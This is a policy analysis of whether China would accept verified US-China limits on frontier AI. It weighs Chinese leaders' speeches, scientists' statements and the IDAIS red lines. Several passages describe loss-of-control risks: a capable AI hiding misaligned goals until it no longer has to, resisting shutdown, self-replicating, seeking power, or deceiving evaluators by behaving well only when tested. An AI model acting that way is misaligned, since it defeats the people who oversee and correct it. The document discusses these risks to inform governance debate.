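# Would China Accept Mutual Limits on Frontier AI? The Evidence and the Dispute

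## The question and how to weigh the evidence

Whether China would accept limits on frontier artificial intelligence (AI) that also bind the United States is disputed. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies build the strongest of these, and China is the only other country with well-funded laboratories close behind. Proposals for mutual limits range from a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions to a cap, verified by inspection, on the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

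Many of the people who argue over such limits fear a catastrophe, chiefly a loss of control in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how this could happen. Training rewards a system for what it does, but the trainers remain largely ignorant of why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in tests, and a system far more capable than its makers would have reasons to resist a shutdown whatever its goals were. They argue that a race between states makes all this worse because it cuts the time for safety work and favours whoever takes the most risk.

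### Two policies from one fear

Coordination advocates want an international agreement instead of a race. One of them is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

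Kokotajlo said in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that he thinks a few months of extra care would be too little. A very capable system might recognise that its goals were wrong and hide them until it no longer had to, so developers cannot count on finding and fixing each fault through testing. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. His group gives the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. He sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen, but he backs it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

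Hawks hold that China will not seriously seek limits or keep them, so the United States must stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in June 2024, partly on safety grounds. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to get safety right, which a country in a close race cannot do. He thought the lead would also let Washington negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime. He also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, which would make losing the race a catastrophe in itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the wider camp as people who think that a race is inevitable and that attempts at cooperation may be dangerously naive.

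Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not start a war as America approached superintelligence, and would then either give in to pressure or be defeated with acceptable losses. The objection is fair, but a hawk can make a similar one about Kokotajlo's plan, which assumes China would honour a deal even when cheating might give it a decisive advantage. Both plans depend on a guess about how Beijing would behave under extreme pressure.

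Some positions fit neither camp neatly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, advocates a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies, and argues that safety talks with China go best when that lead is large. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it writes about, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He nevertheless wants Washington to pursue coordination with Beijing while keeping the export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

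A crux is a factual question whose answer would change someone's position on a larger dispute. Whether Beijing would accept mutual limits is a crux for coordination advocates because their plan needs China to sign. If Beijing would refuse every workable offer, or sign and cheat, negotiation uses up time and the United States loses ground through any restraint it shows in hope of a deal. If Beijing would agree and comply, both governments are running the risks of an unnecessary race. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of one treaty proposal, states that any global regime depends on a deal with China. The answer matters less to hawks, because someone whose chief fear is a dictatorship with superintelligence may want the United States to keep its lead even if Beijing is ready to sign.

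Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. If he is right, the first part of a slowdown would not need China's agreement. The gap between the two countries would presumably narrow as the slowdown continued, and whether China would accept limits would then matter again.

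### Willing to do what?

In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, judged that a grand bargain to end US-China competition in AI was "neither realistic nor desirable", and in the same piece that a narrow conversation about the most extreme risks had become possible. So one analysis can answer both yes and no to the question of whether China is willing. It helps to separate four levels of restraint:

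1. Talking. Officials give speeches, sign declarations of principle and meet for dialogues. Nobody gives up a capability.
2. Sharing information. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, proposes a common list of danger signs in AI models, which a joint committee would keep up to date, and safe channels through which scientists could report alarming behaviour. The two governments would also track malicious groups together.
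3. Limiting uses. Each side promises not to use AI for certain things, such as deciding to launch nuclear weapons, or to keep certain abilities out of criminals' hands. Both go on building better models.
4. Limiting development under verification. Each side accepts a ceiling on the models it builds and lets the other check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes caps on the number of computing operations that go into training a model, with tracking of AI chips to enforce them, and makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other.

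A "yes" from Beijing means something different at each level of commitment. Agreeing to talk means that Beijing sees some advantage in discussion, whether for safety or for its reputation. Willingness to share information implies that it thinks the other side's knowledge is worth having, or that an accident abroad would hurt people in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes the first point to an American audience, arguing that the next advance in safety testing may well come from China and that both countries would gain from exchanging such work. Limits on use can require little sacrifice from a government that never wanted the forbidden use, and outsiders often cannot check them. Only verified limits on development would require Beijing to give up something it would otherwise have and let outsiders confirm that it had done so.

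Governments do not have to reach agreement on the levels in order. Two states can promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions without exchanging test results. Agreement at the lower levels also does not predict agreement at the highest level very well, because verification carries a risk that the other levels mostly lack. Katzke and Futerman take their account of this risk from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal information that helps an enemy.

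Researchers disagree about how severe the tradeoff is for AI. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which rivals can observe anyway. Kokotajlo adds that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that verification hardware might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new one. But Rendall and colleagues argue that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, and that counting chips would then detect much less.

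Even if Beijing wanted verified limits, it would care about the terms. The blogger Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that countries facing a common danger still have to settle their relative power, including who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites with military links. Beijing would see a deal that locked in a decisive American advantage as containment, while Plan A's concessions to China, which include access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. A Chinese refusal of one offer is therefore weak evidence that China would refuse another with different terms.

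### Who can speak for China

Advocates and critics both quote "China", but the people they quote differ greatly in authority. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), for example, puts in one list statements by the president, the premier, an ambassador, a standards committee and several professors. The paper is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns against superintelligence.

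Xi Jinping and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, including Premier Li Qiang, lead the Chinese Communist Party, which stands above the government. Only they could commit China to verified limits on its own AI development. Their speeches also set the line that lower officials repeat, but a speech usually commits them to a direction rather than a particular act.

Each ministry speaks officially within its own field. The Foreign Ministry and its diplomats present China's position abroad. A text they sign binds the state more than any speech does, but only to its terms. The commerce ministry handles trade, so chips and export controls influence its view of any American proposal. Neither ministry can overrule the Party, which matters for treaty design. *A Narrow Path* calls for national AI regulators with real independence from political decisions, and *Local detours on a narrow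 path*, a critique of that plan, expresses doubt that such assumptions fit a one-party state.

Bodies such as TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, rank below the ministries. TC260 also writes AI safety standards and frameworks, which guide Chinese companies and regulators. These documents are good evidence of what the technical bureaucracy takes seriously, but they contain no commitments to foreign governments.

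State media carry the official line, but they also tailor it to an audience. Anthropic's paper contrasts Chinese AI executives, who complain that a shortage of chips is holding them back, with officials and state media, who call export controls futile. Anthropic suspects the officials and state media of trying to influence American policymakers. That suspicion suits Anthropic's own case for the controls, but the contrast still shows why a newspaper commentary may not reveal what Beijing believes.

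Scientists can voice alarm most freely, but they have the least power to commit anyone to a policy. They can still influence the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, to the worries of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and years of manoeuvring by well-placed experts. A warning from such people may show where policy is heading, but it does not show that the government has adopted that policy.

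Companies can make commitments only for themselves. Their conduct is still indirect evidence of the Party's position, because the Party could restrain them and outsiders can see whether it does.

Officials sometimes decline to give any information. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that when a journalist asked in May 2026 who would lead the Chinese side in possible AI talks with Washington, the official answer was that no information was available.

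### Cheap talk and costly signals

Readers can judge a statement by the speaker's authority and by how much the speaker would lose by making it insincerely. Cheap talk is a statement that puts the speaker at little risk, whether or not it is sincere. A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would lose too much by imitating, such as opening its largest data centres to foreign inspectors.

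Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the difference matters. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Beijing is willing to accept verified limits on development. Out of 100 possible cases, Beijing is then willing in 20 and unwilling in 80.

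Suppose an observer puts the chance that Beijing is willing to accept mutual limits at 20 percent, and then a Chinese leader gives a speech calling for global control of AI. Suppose also that such a speech is 95 percent likely if Beijing is willing and 80 percent likely if it is not, because the speech also wins goodwill abroad and because, as some critics charge, talk of safety can serve as a strategy against a rival. In 100 such cases, a willing Beijing would give the speech in 19 and an unwilling Beijing would give it in 64. Beijing is therefore willing in 19 of the 83 cases with a speech, or about 23 percent, so the speech raises the observer's estimate by about three points.

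Suppose instead that Beijing does something that requires a sacrifice, which is 50 percent likely if it is willing to accept mutual limits and 10 percent likely if it is not. Out of 100 hypothetical cases, Beijing would do it in 10 of the 20 where it is willing and 8 of the 80 where it is not. The probability that Beijing is willing therefore rises from 20 percent to 10 in 18, or about 56 percent.

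The result depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 95 to 80, or about 1.2, for the speech and 5 for the costly act. Nine or ten speeches would count as much as one costly act if each were independent evidence, but they are not. Once the leadership has settled on a line, the premier, the diplomats and the newspapers will all repeat it. A long list of quotations such as MIRI's is therefore much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

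On the same figures, the probability that China is willing to accept limits would fall to about 6 percent if no such speech came. Speeches therefore have some value as evidence, because they rule out a China that refuses even to discuss limits. If China took no action that required a sacrifice, the probability would fall only to about 12 percent, because on these figures even a willing China has just a 50 percent chance of taking one.

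An expensive act can be uninformative. If Beijing would censor chatbots to keep political control whether or not it would accept mutual limits, then strict censorship rules may be equally likely in both cases, even if they cost Chinese companies a great deal. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and an observer learns almost nothing about China's willingness to accept limits.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar view of public promises for different reasons. A state that breaks a promise loses some credibility, so the promise constrains it a little. But they doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh the stakes when a government believes its survival depends on the outcome. They put their hopes in verification instead.

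### Two games that look alike from outside

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can explain why Beijing would hold back from limits it was willing to accept. In the example below, each side can either restrain itself or race. The entries are one side's payoffs, again purely for illustration.

| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
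| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in an assurance game, 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

With a 3 in the lower left, this is an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but restrains itself only if it expects the other to do the same. Let *p* be the probability, in one side's view, that the other will restrain itself. Restraint then has an average payoff of 4*p*, and racing has an average payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better only when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* is above two thirds. A side that puts the probability at 60 percent will race, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

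If the 3 is changed to a 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back for every possible value of *p*. Even a side that is certain the other will hold back does better by racing, with a payoff of 5 instead of 4. Reassurance therefore doesn't help, and a deal would have to change the payoffs, for instance through penalties.

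Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the hawks' own premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has reason to attack before the project is finished, and a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army is also powerful enough to threaten the state that built it. Winning alone is therefore worth little. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and every other outcome is worth 2 or less. If we read those other payoffs in line with their description of the game (2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race, 0 for restraint alone), a side should hold back when it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above one in nine. On those numbers, even quite unreliable verification would be enough.

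This all depends on whether governments see the payoffs that way. Katzke and Futerman concede that a state may build superintelligence even if it understands the danger. For example, it will go ahead if it sees a 10 percent chance of disaster in its own project but a 20 percent chance that a rival will build superintelligence if it abstains, with an equally bad result.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a leader and a laggard, without assuming in advance which game they are playing. That depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's prize, the uncertainty over whether superintelligence is possible, and how bad losing control would be. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states consider loss of control terrible enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it less than a rival's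 victory, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Conditions between these two cases can produce the assurance game. Under other conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to keep racing.

That last region is a problem for coordination advocates, since China is the laggard. The danger of near parity gives some support to Anthropic's wish for a large American lead, though in the model a lead does not by itself make the laggard stop. The laggard would stop if it believed that uncontrolled AI is worse than losing. So evidence that Chinese officials privately take loss of control seriously is useful even if it would be dismissed as cheap talk because it commits Beijing to nothing. It helps indicate which game Beijing thinks it is playing.

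GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), by Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. Perhaps it is, but in an assurance game, where shared fear makes both sides want mutual restraint, each still needs grounds to expect it from the other. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the purpose of Plan A as providing this assurance, so that each country could take its time without worrying that the other was cutting corners and racing ahead.

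China's willingness to accept limits may thus be conditional. With the same preferences, its government could race or hold back, depending on which it expects the United States to do. Rendall and colleagues read the present situation this way: they do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

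This makes Chinese conduct hard to interpret, because a government in a prisoner's dilemma and a distrustful government in an assurance game both race. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI progress and also for Washington to keep advanced chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported a hostile reply from the Chinese commerce ministry, which either kind of government could have sent. The two would behave differently only if Beijing had good reason to expect American restraint.

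## What China's leaders have said about AI risk

Chinese leaders and diplomats have publicly warned about AI since at least 2023. The danger they name matters because a government that mainly fears criminal misuse could settle for much less than one that fears loss of control. In the main statements from July 2023 to November 2026, Chinese officials offered talks, shared rules, testing and a new international organisation, but did not propose a cap on the capabilities of AI models or the computing power used to train them.

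### Warnings from 2023 to 2025

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations (UN), gave one of the bluntest warnings in a July 2023 speech to the Security Council. In the passage that MIRI reproduces, he said regulation had to keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He called for testing throughout a system's life cycle and for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That implies a worry that systems might keep acting when people want them to stop, which is close to what coordination advocates fear. He did not say who would control the stop button. Elsewhere in the speech, he accused certain developed countries of seeking technological hegemony, forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' progress.

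Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative that October, one day after Washington tightened its export controls on AI chips. In the text, the Foreign Ministry warned of misuse by terrorists and criminals and said AI should stay under human control. It proposed testing systems according to their level of risk, and it supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. It also said all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and objected to technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. Beijing counts chip controls among the wrongs that AI governance should correct, which is a difficulty for anyone who, like Amodei, wants a deal with Beijing while the controls stay in place.

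In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held a policy meeting known as the Third Plenum and adopted a decision with more than 300 reform measures. One was to set up a system for supervising AI safety. The decision is overwhelmingly about economic development and reform, and the committee named no particular AI danger. But such a decision gives ministries work to do, and since its audience was domestic, the drafters had little reason to place a line meant for foreigners deep inside it.

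Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, came closest to calling the race itself dangerous. He spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, mostly about trade and globalisation. In MIRI's excerpt of the speech, he warned that "reckless competition among countries" on AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted countries to agree on "robust rules" within the UN. A warning about a danger to everyone fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, though an official in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same, since he too would like his rivals to slow down.

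Xi addressed AI in April 2025 at a Politburo study session, where about two dozen top leaders hear an expert lecture and then Xi's instructions. According to the official summary, he said AI brings unprecedented risks and opportunities, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it safe, reliable and controllable. Most of the summary was about catching up, especially through self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software.

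Premier Li Qiang addressed the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, in July 2025. He called for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible" and warned that technological monopoly and restrictions could make AI an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan, published in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Only one of its thirteen headings is mainly about safety. That section proposes risk assessment, emergency response and sharing information about threats, which would reach the second of the four levels of restraint. Most of the others concern infrastructure, data, industry, standards and help for developing countries.

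### Xi in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen

Xi attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 and gave his fullest public statement on AI. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, roughly those that arise inside the systems and those that follow from their use. He proposed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, almost exactly the list from the Politburo session fifteen months earlier. He also said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

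Sentences about risk and control make up roughly an eighth of the English text. Much of the rest concerns economic growth, cultural diversity and help for poorer countries. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but he gave no number, date or responsible body for the measures against loss of control.

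Xi also urged countries to encourage open source, which is hard to reconcile with verified limits. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy and run it, and no government can take it back. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China discusses his call in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. She concludes that Beijing is not ready to give up open source despite its safety concerns, partly because the popularity of Chinese models offers a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

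Xi raised AI with President Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026. Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that he proposed continued dialogue, an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and joint work against misuse. He also said the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of "guarding against each other". He probably meant chip controls. If he meant it more broadly, the remark is an awkward starting point for inspections, because verification is a formal way for rivals to guard against each other.

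The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's official summary of the meeting, published in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. That sentence comes between a paragraph on drugs, migration and online fraud and one on Taiwan.

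Xi gave no warning about AI in the passages on innovation in his speeches to two other audiences that week. A day earlier, in *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific*, Xi (2026) had praised the region's many large AI models to business leaders and called for deeper cooperation on AI as a driver of growth. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, addressed to the heads of the APEC economies, Xi (2026) described AI and the digital economy as "engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged their broad application.

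Trump's rejection of global AI rules made it easy for Xi to call for safety coordination. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI since September. But the ministry's account describes no safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Nobody will ask Xi for the details of his proposal when Trump has already rejected global rules, so the exchange in Shenzhen is weak evidence of what Xi would have done if Trump had agreed.

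### How "loss of control" reached Xi's speeches

Chinese policy documents have stated for years that AI must be *kekong*, "controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, points out in DigiChina that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. So a foreign reader who sees "human control" in a Chinese speech can't assume that the speaker is worried about an AI system resisting its operators.

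*Shikong*, "loss of control", is a more specific term than "human control", and Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI systems running amok. Xi had used the term in January 2026 at a Politburo session about future technologies in general. The Shanghai speech, three years after Zhang had asked for a stop button, was his first known use of it about AI in particular. In the published accounts of his later meetings with Trump, Xi went back to "human control".

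Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a broader change in how Chinese leaders talk about safety. They used to leave it to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing, but Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai and had dwelt on it a few days earlier at a national science and technology conference. Lu argues in DigiChina that officials paid little attention to the safety of the underlying models while Chinese models lagged behind. They thought rules for particular applications were enough, and they saw threats to human survival as less imminent than some Western researchers did. Lu argues that officials have more reason to care about model safety now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier.

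If Lu is right, concern in Beijing should grow as Chinese AI improves, which would help advocates of coordination. But she also thinks better models give Chinese leaders a commercial reason to sound concerned, because they want foreign customers to trust Chinese AI. She leaves open whether they will act on the concerns they express.

Arcesati is more doubtful that Xi shares the fears of Western safety researchers. The day before the speech, the Party's leading theory journal published an essay that defined human control broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Someone with that worry might want schools to limit chatbots but have no interest in a ceiling on AI training. Xi's remark about "inherent" risks suggests he may share the researchers' fears, since it could refer to flaws in the design of models. In September 2026, TC260 wrote more explicitly that recursive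 self-improvement might outrun human control, but no leader has said this in public.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

These speeches have produced one institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li proposed a global AI cooperation body in July 2025, and Xi announced a year later that it "has come into being in Shanghai". He called it China's answer to the call of the Global South, meaning developing countries, and said its task was to promote both AI development and governance. He did not list its members or mention any power to inspect laboratories or restrict what they build.

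Coordination advocates can point out that China's 2023 Initiative supported UN discussions about an international institution. WAICO, the organisation China then set up, has a different purpose. Schaefer describes it in DigiChina as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance, a counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations were not very successful, but she thinks this offer is more attractive than most because many countries can't afford the best American models and had no part in writing the existing rules. In July 2026 she still wanted to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that WAICO was gaining ground.

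WAICO might usefully teach regulators in poorer countries how to test AI systems. But it is unlikely to produce mutual limits, because the United States would have to accept rules from a body that China hosts and, if Schaefer is right, designed to rival Western institutions.

### A memo of favourable quotations

MIRI's memo of promising Chinese statements illustrates how coordination advocates use these statements. It presents them as evidence of a desire in China "to coordinate on the problem of AI". Its quotations from the Shanghai speech match the official English text, but the memo's cuts change the impression the quotations give.

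MIRI uses an ellipsis to join Xi's remark about AI "advancing at a staggering speed" to his call to "forestall loss of control". In the full text, the speed of AI was Xi's reason for making sure that its development is "for the positive, for good and for humanity". He mentioned loss of control in the next sentence, after a demand for precise and effective oversight. The shortened version makes Xi sound more alarmed than the full text does, though he might well accept it as a fair summary.

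MIRI makes a more important omission when it quotes Xi's wish for laws and warning systems that keep AI "always under human control" but leaves out the next sentence. In that sentence, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", a phrase that Chinese officials regularly use against American technology restrictions. He also objected to placing one country's security above that of others. So the paragraph that MIRI uses as evidence of willingness also contains a hint of what Beijing would want in return. MIRI likewise quotes Xi's call for a "consensus-based global governance framework" without his surrounding remarks about coordinating development strategies and technical standards and helping the Global South. And it includes Zhang's comparison of AI to a runaway horse but not his complaint about hegemony.

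None of this makes the quotations false, and a memo about promising signals doesn't need to list discouraging ones. But an American negotiator who relied on it would learn that Chinese leaders talk about control without learning what they want in return.

MIRI has revised the memo at least once. In the July 2026 version, MIRI wrote that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control". The 13 October version omits those words, which is an improvement because Xi had called for preventive measures without describing how an escape might happen. MIRI also added TC260's passage on self-improving AI, but not the Foreign Ministry's September rebuke to the American call for a slowdown. Xi's remarks at the White House that month are missing too, although they would have helped MIRI's case, so the update may have been incomplete. Still, the rebuke responded to an actual call for restraint, so it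 is more informative than another general speech in favour of safety.

### Foreign and domestic audiences

Hawks can read all this as diplomacy aimed at developing countries. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) describes the Shanghai speech as presenting a vision of AI diplomacy to challenge American dominance. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, an Associated Press report (Ng and Chan, 2026), has a headline about Xi's "symphony of global cooperation". Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, writes that policymakers in Washington are not the target audience for such lines. Most countries have no frontier laboratory, and their leaders worry about being shut out of an economy built on AI. On this reading, talking about safety helps China look responsible while it recruits partners and customers.

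The promises in the Shanghai speech support the hawks' reading, since every numerical one was for developing countries. That reading fits Xi's meetings with Trump less well, where he raised human control with the one leader whose agreement mutual limits would need. Hawks could answer that Beijing published its account of both meetings for the world to read.

Coordination advocates reply that a speech by Xi also serves as instructions to Chinese officials. Xinhua's *Working together to advance AI for the positive* (2026) presented the Shanghai speech as an outline of China's "policy positions and guiding principles". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the conference, describes in DigiChina how officials and academics on stage gave policy signals that companies would then interpret and might gain from following. Schaefer expected the practical results to be more testing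 of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

Outsiders can check this reply. If regulators impose costly safety rules on Chinese companies after such a speech, Xi's words did more than win support abroad. When Lu wrote, the requirements on the underlying models were still modest. Tighter rules would also need careful interpretation. Arcesati mentions reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open-source models, but she can't tell whether Beijing fears unsafe AI or the leak of know-how to rivals.

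If officials take Xi's words as instructions, that applies to the whole speech. It has a few sentences about preventing loss of control and many more about building AI and spreading it through every industry.

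## Chinese scientists' warnings and red lines

Several of China's leading computer scientists have called for much stronger limits on AI than its political leaders have. They want governments to register large training runs and ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. The names that recur are Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Advocates of coordination quote them as evidence that China wants limits, but none of the four holds a post with the authority to accept limits on China's behalf.

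### Signatures from 2023 to 2025

Zeng signed the earliest of the well-known texts, a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked laboratories to pause giant AI experiments. MIRI's memo cites his signature. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At least seven of the statement's several hundred signatories listed a Chinese institution or company as their affiliation. Zhang and Zeng were among them, along with two academics in Beijing, researchers at the companies SenseTime and ByteDance, and Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI.

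Yao and Xue co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a May 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

The most demanding of these texts is the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, also from the Future of Life Institute. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* counted almost 65,000 signatures within the month and named Yao among the scientists. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang. The institute also lists an AI executive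 called Peng Zhang, who is probably the chief executive of Zhipu AI, one of China's main model developers. If so, the head of a company competing to reach the AI frontier has endorsed the prohibition, although the statement has no enforcement clause and he would face no penalty under it.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists set out their proposals in most detail at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao and Zhang convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum runs the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Most participants are senior computer scientists or governance scholars, with a few former officials and company executives. They draft a joint statement over several days and have sometimes presented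 it to officials afterwards.

The Chinese conveners sounded milder than the Western ones at first. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from his research centre, CHAI, Russell said that developers who cannot show their systems are safe should not build them, "Full stop." Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao called for people to work together as a global community.

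Five months later, at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, they all signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which was much more specific. IDAIS lists 13 of the 25 signatories as coming from China, compared with four of 20 at Oxford. The 13 included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research. The statement names five red lines, meaning things that AI systems must never do or be able to do. The signatories left the tests to be worked out later, so what each line would require of a developer is partly open to interpretation.

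1. Autonomous replication or improvement. No system should copy or improve itself, or create another of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. A developer would have to keep a model from getting at its own weights and make sure that a person authorises any training run the model helps to set up.
2. Power seeking. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". A developer would need to limit the money, accounts and computing power that a model can acquire, and keep watching it after release. "Unduly" leaves a lot of room, since an AI agent that runs a business has to acquire something.
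3. Assisting weapon development. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A developer would have to compare what people can do with and without the model, then filter dangerous material out of the training data or block the requests.
4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A model that has the skill but refuses to use it would still be over the line, so training it to refuse would not be enough.
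5. Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. A developer would need tests that a model cannot pass by behaving well only when it detects a test, which probably means studying its internal workings as well as its answers.

The signatories said developers should have to show, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will stay within the red lines. They wanted governments to start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds immediately. Under their proposal, countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. They also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

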